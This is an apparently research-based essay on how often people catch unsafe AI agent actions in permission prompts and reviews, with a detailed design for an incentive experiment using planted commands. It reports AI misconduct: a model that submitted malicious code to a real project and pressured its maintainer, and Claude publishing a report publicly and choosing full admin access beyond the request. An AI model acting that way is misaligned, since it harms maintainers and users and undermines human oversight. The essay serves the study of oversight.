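The 8.6% is hard to compare with the other catch rates because it comes from a survey at the end, which asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual. Both "yes" and "unsure" counted as noticing, and only 2.7% of answers described the problem correctly. Li and colleagues also report that 85 participants perceived an attack and 218 did not. The 8.6% is therefore probably a share of tasks, and more than a quarter of participants noticed something in at least one of their three tasks.

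In the study by Hossain and colleagues, nobody had anything at stake, but the evidence on the screen still made a large difference to how many unsafe requests people caught. With a bare prompt, which showed neither the details of the action nor the user's original restriction, people caught 45%. Adding the details raised this to 57%, and adding the restriction and a full log of earlier steps raised it to 68%. People caught 76% with a fourth display, which gave the same facts as the log but connected them in one statement of what the action would do.

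False alarms rose too, from 8% to 14%, but d' still increased from about 1.3 to 1.8, so the better displays helped people tell unsafe actions from safe ones as well as making them more suspicious. They also increased the typical decision time from 16 seconds to 33. Only 20 reviewers used each display, and the advantage of the connected statement over the plain log could be due to chance. The improvement from the bare prompt to the fullest display is much less likely to be.

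The catch rate also depends on what a researcher counts as unsafe. One of the seven forbidden actions in Yan's study was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people approved. The call went beyond the instructions, but many users would have welcomed it. Without that action, the catch rate rises from 60% to 68%.

Players in the game split almost evenly over whether an agent should read a settings file that contains passwords on some computers and nothing secret on others. Unlike the players, a developer knows whether the file on their own computer contains passwords. Catch rates for such commands may therefore be higher at work even if developers are no more motivated than the players were.

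### What approval rates can and can't reveal

In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier figure of 93%. It is tempting to conclude that reviewers catch almost nothing, but an approval rate is not a catch rate. The share of prompts that people refuse depends on three quantities:

$$\text{refusal rate} = p \times \text{catch rate} + (1-p) \times \text{false alarm rate}$$

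Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is unsafe and that users refuse 30 in 1,000. The unsafe prompt may be one of the 30, or all 30 may be harmless commands that users found pointless. Users could therefore approve 97% of prompts whether they caught every unsafe one or none. When unsafe prompts are common, the refusal rate does limit how many users could have caught. If 10% of prompts were unsafe, users who refused 3% of all prompts would catch at most 30% of the unsafe ones. But Anthropic expects most prompts to be for safe, routine commands.

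The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they don't click through every dialogue by reflex. But this rate doesn't measure how well they spot dangerous plans, because people also reject a plan when they prefer a different approach or have changed their minds. They also lose little by rejecting a plan, since the agent hasn't done any of the work yet.

Many actions at work never reach a reviewer. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If dangerous actions were equally common in all sessions, a reviewer who caught 60% of the dangerous actions they were asked to approve would catch at most 45% of all dangerous actions. A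 study that shows every participant every prompt leaves out the actions that skip review.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Of these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database.

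These people had something to lose, and harmful actions still got through. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are a poor guide to how often that happens in general. Users also chose their own mode, so the difference between modes may partly reflect differences in the users and their work.

In the tester study, people missed almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. In the flagged sessions, serious harm was only about 2.6 times as common with manual approval as with the classifier. If dangerous actions came up equally often in both modes, and the classifier missed between 11% and 17% of them (its error rates in Anthropic's two tests), then people at work would have missed roughly 29% to 45%. They would have caught between 55% and 71%, far more than the testers' 13.6%.

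This estimate is a fragile inference. Auto mode lets the agent run for longer without interruption, so it has more opportunities to do something dangerous. If auto mode sessions contained three times as many dangerous attempts as manual sessions, the human miss rate would be as high as in the tester study. The miss rate could also be lower than estimated, because some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that a user's own rules had exempted from review. Anthropic would need to publish how many dangerous actions the agent attempted in each mode, and how many of them a person saw, before anyone could calculate the actual catch rate.

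### Do people check more when more is at risk?

Software practitioners say they oversee agents more closely when the stakes are higher. *Let the Agent Do It?* combined 18 interviews with a survey of 115 people, of whom 70.1% reported overseeing an agent more closely when the work was important or risky, and 76.6% reported checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Only 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, which is closer to a direct comparison of stakes. But respondents could select several statements, and some may have left this one blank because they didn't think it worth mentioning. Personal projects can also matter a great deal to their owners.

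Dissanayake and colleagues heard similar accounts when they interviewed regular AI users. One would not use an AI system's output directly if the task was "high-priority or high-value". But high stakes often come with a deadline. A practitioner with three hours to deliver some work described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything. About a third of the survey's respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The true figure may be higher, because people tend to notice their own lapses only after something goes wrong.

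In HAT-Lab, what people said about their own checking hardly predicted how many problems they noticed. Participants who reported before the study that they often double-checked AI output noticed 8.3% of the problems, and the rest noticed 8.2%. Yan's participants also didn't always act on the limits they had stated. In 56 cases, a participant had to decide in a prompt whether to allow an action they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

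Li and colleagues argue that knowing a task is risky doesn't make people safer. Participants rated the problem in a medical task as the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. This is weak evidence about real stakes because no patient depended on their work. They also gave the ratings after they had finished, so they may not have been thinking about the risk while they worked. Across all nine tasks, participants noticed the more serious problems more often, which suggests the opposite of what Li and colleagues argue.

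One incident from July 2026 involved a reviewer with something real to protect. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of several AI models, with their usual safety filters switched off, when some of the models acted against people outside the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that in the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressured the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer "caught and refused to approve" the code, according to an institute statement quoted by the legal news service Out-Law. The institute knows of no real-world harm.

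The maintainer had more reason to be careful than any tester, because accepting the code could have harmed everyone who used the project. Maintainers also expect to judge contributions from strangers, some of which are bad, whereas a developer who sees a permission prompt has asked the agent for help and usually wants it to continue.

One success is very weak evidence of how often maintainers catch such code. A maintainer with the testers' 13.6% catch rate would also have stopped it about one time in seven. The case would probably have become known even if the maintainer had approved the code. By AISI's account, its own monitoring had flagged data leaving one of its systems on 28 July, and staff found the malicious submission when they then reviewed the agent's activity.

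### Which oversight tasks should respond to stakes?

Every expected effect in this table is an inference, because nobody has varied the stakes in these tasks with real agents. The last column describes the evidence behind each inference.

| Task | Expected effect of real stakes on the catch rate | Main reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single permission prompts | Large for obvious dangers, small when the prompt lacks the evidence | People often miss these dangers because they don't read or don't care | Moderate but indirect, from bank logins and small payments |
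| Long monitoring | Moderate, if one miss could be disastrous | Motivation can sustain attention, but rare dangers stay easy to miss | Moderate, from short laboratory tasks |
| Plan review | Small to moderate | People already engage with plans, and a plan may not mention the danger | Weak |
| Code review | Moderate to large for skilled reviewers with time | They can use extra effort to run tests | Weak, from correlations and the maintainer's case |
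| Auditing long records | Small | More reading may not show which oddities matter | Good evidence that the task is hard, none on stakes |
| Judging work beyond one's expertise | Very small, apart from more refusals and referrals | Effort rarely replaces missing knowledge | Strongest, from randomised experiments, but not with agents |

The game suggests that people could catch many more dangerous commands in single permission prompts than Anthropic's testers did. Players missed only 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on a computer, while the testers missed 86% of commands that the company calls clearly dangerous. If the two sets of commands were about equally obvious, most testers could have recognised the danger had they been looking for it. A developer with a live system to protect has a reason to look for it even without a game's instructions.

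Real stakes should have a smaller effect when the danger is less obvious. Players missed 35% of the commands that read files outside the agent's task, including stored passwords. Three threats were visible only in the agent's log just above the prompt, and players missed these 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of the same type. Players were working against a time limit, so someone with more to lose might well have taken the time to read the log. If the log hadn't shown the danger either, caring more would have helped only people who looked elsewhere.

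None of the six studies tested people monitoring for hours. The game was short and its players expected threats, but their miss rate still rose towards the end. Wauters points out that they may have been rushing to fit in a few more commands. The laboratory results suggest that fear of one large loss would help someone monitoring a live system, as long as they believed the loss could happen during their shift. Even so, people will probably still miss many rare dangers when the stakes are serious, as radiologists did in a working clinic.

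**Plan review.** No study in the table measured how often people catch an unsafe plan. The closest evidence is in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies, each with 12 people checking a web-browsing agent's work. In the first, participants could edit the agent's plan before it started and take over at any point. They had reason to pay attention, because they were trying to get the tasks right, but 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from aquarium passes still produced a wrong answer.

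When people in these studies accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. A plan shows only the intended process, so reading it closely could make a reviewer more confident without revealing where the agent will go wrong. Real stakes might still help reviewers catch dangers visible in the plan, such as a step that replaces the only copy of a database.

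People may also be reluctant to decide in advance what an assistant can do. Yan let 35 people set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. For 114 of the 140 rules, they chose to have the assistant ask each time. They then approved two thirds of the forbidden actions that it asked about, more than people who had no rules. These participants had nothing to lose, and more of them might have chosen "never" if they had been risking their own money. That would have blocked the action without relying on their attention later.

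The main reason to expect stakes to matter in code review is that reviewers can do more than look at the code. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they found and fixed a silent defect, and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent checking. But programmers who fixed one defect and missed another also rated their checking as more thorough on the task where they succeeded.

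The programmers fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice could explain some of the increase, but it fits the idea that people check more once they know checking matters. A visible failure may have had a similar but brief effect. The programmers fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

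Confidence may limit the effect of higher stakes. In 34 of the 43 tasks where programmers missed the defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. People who think they have finished have little reason to continue, unless the stakes are high enough that feeling confident doesn't satisfy them. Skill also matters. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people.

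**Auditing long records.** In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people who audited records of research barely beat chance. They were not paid for successful detection, but higher stakes would probably just make worried auditors report more records as suspicious, whether or not anything was wrong with them. Better-designed records may help more. However, in the last of the three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a new display of the agent's work helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

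Experiments with financial incentives give the clearest guidance on how stakes affect people judging work beyond their expertise, because even large bonuses mostly made people spend longer on problems they didn't know how to approach.

However, subject expertise is not always the kind of expertise that oversight requires. In HAT-Lab, when the warning was weakest, people with advanced technical skills noticed slightly fewer of the problems than everyone else (6.8% against 9.6%). Li and colleagues attribute this to experts judging the quality of the agent's work but assuming that it was acting in good faith. The comparison included only 69 experts and 114 others, so chance is an equally good explanation. If Li and colleagues are right, a company could put well-qualified people with a lot to lose in charge of an agent, and they would still spend their extra effort checking the quality of its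 work instead of whether it could be trusted.

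## How should a test with credible stakes be designed?

An experiment that varies only what reviewers stand to lose could start with permission prompts, because real stakes seem likely to matter there and Anthropic's 13.6% figure provides a baseline.

### The job and the price of a mistake

Experimenters should first specify the job that the test simulates, because payoffs that suit a developer with a live database would be wrong for someone building a hobby game. Suppose the test simulates the work of a developer at an online shop who spends a working day building a feature with a coding agent and approves its commands one at a time. According to Anthropic, developers who answer permission prompts have to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, so 120 prompts in six hours would be realistic.

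The next step is to put a price on each kind of mistake. Anthropic graded the harm in real sessions from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (such as leaking a company's entire source code). Deleting rows from a production database scored 7. If engineers need 25 hours at $100 an hour to restore those rows, a miss costs $2,500. A false alarm, where the action is needlessly refused, might waste 15 minutes, including the time the developer takes to get back into the work. That comes to $25 at the same rate, so a miss is 100 times as expensive as a false alarm.

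These prices are guesses, and leaked data could cost far more than deleted rows. A company could get better estimates by separately asking several people who have handled such incidents. If their ratios ranged from 30 to 1,000, it would be worth testing more than one ratio.

The experimenters also have to decide whether to base payoffs on how mistakes affect the company or the developer. A deletion that costs the company $2,500 may mean only an awkward meeting for the developer, while the developer bears most of the delay from a needless refusal. Payoffs based on the company's losses show how people would review if they cared about mistakes as much as their employer does, but payoffs based on the developer's own losses would better predict what developers do now.

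### Four groups

A computer randomly assigns participants to four groups. Everyone does the same kind of work with the same agent. The experimenters plant an unsafe command in two of the 120 prompts, one in the morning and one in the afternoon, each at a random point.

| Group | Guaranteed pay | What depends on their decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | $480 | Nothing |
| Equal bonus | $360 | $1 for each correct decision, up to $120 |
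| Heavy loss for misses | $360 | They start with another $120 and lose $50 for each unsafe command approved and 50 cents for each safe one refused |
| Named person | $480 | They explain their decisions to a senior engineer at the end of the day |

Both bonus groups have $120 at stake, but someone who approves everything keeps $118 of it in the equal-bonus group and only $20 in the heavy-loss group. The equal bonus resembles what many incentivised studies offer. If it barely changed how well people catch unsafe actions and the heavy loss changed it a lot, earlier null results would be weaker evidence about jobs in which a miss is a disaster.

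Participants in the fourth group learn the engineer's name and job before they start. Their conversation with the engineer has to cover needless refusals as well as approvals, or they could protect themselves by refusing more. The conversations also have to actually happen, which takes about 58 hours of the engineer's time for 350 people at ten minutes each.

The ratio of 100 to 1 imitates the job only if participants expect unsafe commands to be about as rare in the test as at work. Suppose one action in 1,000 is unsafe at work. A participant who expects the same rate in the test would expect to lose $6 on average by approving all 120 commands and $60 by refusing them all. But a participant who guesses that two commands are unsafe would expect to lose $100 by approving everything and only $59 by refusing everything. If a pilot shows that many people guess this, the experimenters should lower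 the ratio to about 6 to 1. By the payoff formula, that would offset the higher expected prevalence and return the best threshold to where it is at work.

### Real consequences without real harm

Every participant should work on a copy of one of their own projects, disconnected from live systems and with its passwords replaced. All participants then know the project they're working on, so familiarity can't explain a difference between the groups. The planted commands never run, as in Anthropic's study. Participants keep the feature they build, which gives them a reason to care about the work, and refusing commands delays them as it would in their jobs.

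Participants in an extra group could risk some of that work. If one of them approved a planted deletion, the software would remove that person's last hour of changes and restore them at the end of the day. Participants would know beforehand that they could lose changes temporarily, so the warning would be true and the harm limited to some lost time.

Losing money is easier to arrange, but the money should feel like the participant's own. A week before the test, everyone could earn the $120 by completing a coding exercise, and then see it in an account under their name. The guaranteed $360 alone has to be fair pay for six hours, so that nobody who makes mistakes is underpaid.

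Donations are a weaker substitute. In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) had 9,861 people press two keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair of presses. Everyone received $1 for taking part, and the extra payment they could earn depended on their group.

| Extra payment per 100 points | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1,521 |
| 1 cent to the participant | 2,029 |
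| 10 cents to the participant | 2,175 |
| 1 cent to the Red Cross | 1,907 |
| 10 cents to the Red Cross | 1,918 |
| 50% chance of 2 cents to the participant | 1,977 |
| 1% chance of $1 to the participant | 1,896 |

People worked harder for the charity than for nothing, but no harder when it received ten times as much. They seem to have cared more about helping than about how much they helped. A donation could therefore make people feel that their decision matters to someone else, but it might not convey that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

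### Consent, deception and warnings

Economists would object to lying about any of these consequences. Gneezy reports that *Experimental Economics*, the field's leading journal, does not consider papers that involve deception. The main practical argument is that people who have learned to expect tricks stop believing the instructions. In an experiment Gneezy cites, researchers deceived some participants, told them so afterwards and invited them back. They were significantly less likely to return than participants who had not been deceived, and many who did return behaved differently. A study of stakes is especially vulnerable to this distrust because it depends on participants believing what they are told about their pay.

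Most economists distinguish between making a false statement and withholding information, and they accept some withholding. A planted command looks like a false statement, since the agent never proposed it. Researchers can address this by stating in the consent form, a week in advance, that they may alter or insert some of the messages, without saying which or how many. Gneezy describes a similar solution in a game where some opponents were real people and others were simulated. The experimenters told participants this and paid them only for playing the real people.

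Even a generous deception can make stakes less credible. *Incentive-Tuning* describes a study that promised a $2 bonus to "at least the top 50%" of participants and then paid everyone. The promise was literally true, but participants who talked to each other afterward would have had less reason to believe the next one. In the experiment proposed here, anyone who loses $50 under the rules must actually forfeit the money.

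Psychologists have looser rules. The American Psychological Association allows deception when no effective alternative is feasible, but researchers must explain it no later than the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data. The experimenters should do both even if their ethics committee doesn't count planted commands as deception. They could wait to explain the deception until the last participant has finished, so that early participants don't tip off later ones. The committee will also want to know who can see the private code, when the experimenters will delete it, and how they will treat people who feel foolish about a miss. Telling those people how common misses are would help.

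Warnings are harder to deal with because offering people a reward for catching unsafe actions also warns them to expect some. All four groups therefore need the same notice that the agent occasionally proposes unsafe actions. The notice can appear among other instructions, such as to write tests and follow the project's style, much as it would at work.

A fifth group, with flat pay and no warning notice, would measure ordinary attention. Comparing it with the flat-pay group that received the notice would show the effect of the notice alone. The fifth group would also be the only one that resembles Anthropic's testers.

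### Paying everyone or a few, for all decisions or one

Experimenters on a budget often pay only some participants. Instead of putting $120 at stake for everyone, they could give one person in ten an account of $1,200 and multiply the losses by ten. The average cost would be the same, and losing $500 for a miss might feel more like a real disaster. But everyone else would have nothing to lose, and people might work less hard if they expected not to be chosen.

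In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, a 1% chance of $1 produced about 74% of the extra effort that a guaranteed cent did. A 50% chance of 2 cents produced 90%, though the margin of error includes 100%. Random payment therefore weakened the incentive somewhat when the chance of payment was small. But a one-in-ten chance of payment has also produced more effort in a laboratory than guaranteed payment with the same average cost.

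In *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024) tested payment methods on more than 3,800 people. In one experiment, participants named a price for a card that they could exchange for a known amount of money, so any other price was a mistake. Neither the payment method nor the certainty of payment affected these mistakes. This result gives only limited support for random payment, because imaginary payments worked as well as real ones, so the task could hardly have shown whether a small chance of payment is worse than certain payment.

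A better test needs a task in which real money changes behaviour. In *Testing the effectiveness of lottery incentives in online experiments*, Ahles, Palma and Drichoutis (2024) asked people to bid for a steak and shipped it to those who bought one. According to a summary by Drichoutis and colleagues, people bid less when a purchase might be real than when it was imaginary, and a 10% or 1% chance of its being real worked about as well as certainty. But naming an honest price takes little effort, whereas reviewing 120 commands takes a lot. The key-pressing task is more like reviewing commands, so the experiment should pay everyone.

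The test should also count every decision toward the payout. *Pay one or pay all* (Gneezy, Charness and Halladay, 2016) discusses paying for a random subset of decisions instead and multiplying the amounts to compensate. This avoids some distortions, such as people changing their behaviour because of what they have already won or lost. But if one decision is drawn from 120, the chance that it is a particular planted command is 1 in 120, so the loss would have to be $6,000 to match a certain loss of $50 on average.

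Counting every decision has two drawbacks. Someone who knows they have already lost $100 has little money left to protect, so participants should not see their balance until the end of the day. Counting every decision may also make people more cautious. Drichoutis and colleagues found that people choosing between two risky gambles picked the safer one more often if all their choices counted. This could affect the comparison between the heavy-loss and flat-pay groups, but it would affect the comparison between the heavy-loss and equal-bonus groups much less, because every decision counts in both.

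### Gains or losses

The heavy-loss group differs from the equal-bonus group in two ways. It has much more to lose from a miss than from a false alarm, and the instructions describe the payments as losses. The wording might have an effect of its own, because people often dislike losing money more than they like gaining the same amount.

Describing pay as something to lose, rather than something to gain, probably has a small effect. DellaVigna and Pope promised some people 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points and gave others the 40 cents with a warning that they would lose it if they fell short. The second group scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. Ferraro and Tracy (2022), in *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity*, pooled earlier experiments and found that loss framing raised productivity by 0.33 standard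 deviations in laboratory experiments but only 0.02 in field experiments. They also found signs of publication bias in the laboratory results. In their own experiment, most workers preferred pay described as a gain, and only the 20% who preferred the loss version were detectably more productive with it.

Framing bonuses as potential losses can even backfire at work. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) randomised how 294 car dealerships received sales bonuses. Some got the money in advance and had to return it if they missed their targets. The estimates are imprecise but suggest substantial harm, which the researchers attribute partly to stronger incentives to game the scheme.

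An experimenter can separate the effect of the wording from that of the payoffs by describing the same amounts as gains to half of the heavy-loss group. These participants would hear that they can earn $50 for each unsafe command they stop and 50 cents for each safe one they let through, with a fixed sum to make the totals equal. If both halves behaved alike, the payoffs would explain the effect.

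### What to record

The main results are the catch rate and the false alarm rate in each group. Suppose the flat-pay group catches 13.6% of unsafe commands and refuses 3% of safe ones, for a d' of about 0.8. If the heavy-loss group catches 25% and refuses 7%, its d' is also about 0.8, so its members have only lowered their threshold for refusing. If it catches 25% and still refuses 3%, its d' is about 1.2, so its members have become better at telling unsafe commands from safe ones. Each person sees only two unsafe commands, which makes individual d' too noisy, so the experimenters should estimate it for whole groups.

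The software should also log how long each prompt stays open and any checks the participant runs before deciding. It should count asking a colleague separately from refusing.

Before explaining the test, the experimenters should use a short questionnaire to ask participants whether any command had looked dangerous, and then show them both planted commands again. This would help separate people who never noticed the danger from people who noticed it and didn't mind. The experimenters should also ask participants how many unsafe commands they had expected, how much they thought they would lose by missing one, and how likely they thought the experimenters were to really deduct the money or hold the interview.

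The main analysis should include everyone, even people who didn't believe in the stakes. Those people may be unusually careful or careless reviewers, so dropping them from only some groups would undo the random assignment. If few people believed in the stakes, a null result would show that the experimenters failed to create credible ones.

Published studies often leave out such details. *Incentive-Tuning* reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI and found that 83 mentioned base pay, 52 mentioned a bonus and eight mentioned neither. (It reports 41 papers with base pay alone, but that figure seems to include five with only a bonus, so the true number is probably 36.) Only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results, and five described how they explained the incentives to participants. One of those five tested whether participants understood the payments before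 they began, which would be worth copying here.

The review proposes a template that states the purpose of the incentives, the hourly rate, the average and median pay, and how performance determined the bonus. The report of this experiment should also include the exact wording of the payment instructions and the distribution of earnings. An average of $420 in the heavy-loss group could mean that most people lost about $60, or that some lost $100 and others almost nothing.

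### Who should take part, and how many

Participants should be developers who have recently used a coding agent and approved its commands by hand. Many users no longer do this consistently. Anthropic reports that 62% have used a mode that bypasses permission checks or have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Experimenters should therefore record which planted commands each participant's usual settings would have allowed without a prompt.

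The number of participants depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. To compare a catch rate of p₁ in one group with p₂ in another, when each person sees one unsafe command, a standard formula gives the number of people per group:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise from 13.6% to 20%, n is about 535 per group, so comparing two groups would require about 1,070 people, roughly Anthropic's whole sample. Detecting a rise to 25% would require only 187 people per group, but a study that small could miss a useful improvement.

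The notice about unsafe actions may increase the number of people needed. If it raised the flat-pay group's catch rate to 40%, detecting the same gain of 6.4 percentage points would take about 940 people per group, because results vary more by chance when rates are closer to one half. A pilot with flat pay should therefore come first, to measure the catch rate with the notice in place.

Showing each person more unsafe commands reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because someone who misses one is more likely to miss the next. If each person sees m unsafe commands and the correlation between a person's results is r, the test needs n × (1 + (m − 1)r)/m people. The table assumes a correlation of 0.3 and a rate of 20 prompts an hour.

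| Unsafe commands per person | People per group | Prevalence in a 60-prompt session | Best catch rate at that prevalence | Hours each to keep prevalence at 1 in 60 | Total hours per group at 1 in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 535 | 1.7% | 15% | 3 | 1,605 |
| 2 | 348 | 3.3% | 25% | 6 | 2,088 |
| 4 | 255 | 6.7% | 37% | 12 | 3,060 |
| 8 | 208 | 13.3% | 53% | 24 | 4,992 |

The fourth column is for a reviewer with a d' of 2 who knows the prevalence and considers misses and false alarms equally bad. Packing eight unsafe commands into one session could raise the catch rate by far more than the 6.4 points the experiment is trying to detect. The groups could still be compared, but their catch rates would be a poor guide to how often reviewers catch unsafe commands at work. Keeping prevalence at 1 in 60 avoids this but requires longer sessions, and total hours rise even though fewer people are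 needed.

Two unsafe commands in a six-hour day is a reasonable compromise. Stakes may affect how well people catch obvious and subtle commands differently, so the test can include one of each, in random order. Catching the first might put people on guard, so the experimenters should also analyse the first command separately. Five groups of 348 would require 1,740 people, and payments would total up to about $835,000.

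The main comparison, chosen in advance, should be between flat pay and heavy loss. Testing all three forms of stakes against flat pay, with the same overall risk of a false positive, would raise the number of people needed per group from 348 to about 464. A team with less money should test fewer groups rather than put fewer people in each. A study of only flat pay and heavy loss, with one unsafe command in a three-hour session, would need 1,070 people and cost about $257,000.

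### Planted errors in ordinary work

Even a good experiment lacks the stakes developers already have in their jobs. A company could test its developers under those stakes by planting unsafe commands among their everyday prompts. Airports have long used a similar method, threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After deciding, the screener sees a message that the threat was artificial. Screeners can't know in advance which threats are artificial, so they have the same reason to look for them as for real ones.

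This method can overstate the catch rate, because screeners may learn to recognise pictures that the software reuses or blends in badly. Screeners also learn from the messages, so the method trains them as well as testing them, and they see artificial threats much more often than real bombs. False alarms are harder to count than misses, because a bag with no artificial threat may still contain something forbidden, so someone has to search each flagged bag and record the result.

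Planted commands would have to fit the session around them. Yin and colleagues advise that altered outputs should resemble the AI's natural mistakes, and Anthropic's own incidents could serve as models. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only billing access, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Either action would look odd in a session where nobody had tried to upload a report or asked for access.

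Employees should agree in advance that the company may plant commands at unannounced times over a set period, for example the next year. They need a real chance to refuse, which is difficult when the request comes from their employer. Managers should see only group totals. This wouldn't weaken the stakes, because the developer still has good reason to think the command is real when deciding. As soon as the developer responds, the software should tell them that nothing ran, so that nobody investigates an incident that didn't happen. It should plant nothing during a real emergency.

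Airports also use covert tests, in which undercover staff try to carry mock weapons or explosives through a checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that American screeners had failed 67 of 70 such tests by the Department of Homeland Security. These screeners had real passengers to protect, so responsibility alone doesn't guarantee detection. But the testers chose what to carry and how, so the figure doesn't show the miss rate for ordinary threats. It also leaves out false alarms. Covert tests lose their value if screeners hear that testers are on site. They are better for finding weaknesses in the whole process than for measuring how often individual screeners miss threats.

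Researchers could measure how well the experiment imitates real stakes by planting the same unsafe commands in the experiment and in developers' jobs. Suppose developers caught 14% of them in the experiment with flat pay, 26% with a large penalty for misses, and 50% at work. The penalty would then have closed a third of the gap between the flat-pay experiment and real work. The comparison would be fair only if the developers were similar, worked on their own projects in both settings, had received the same notice, and saw unsafe commands about as often.
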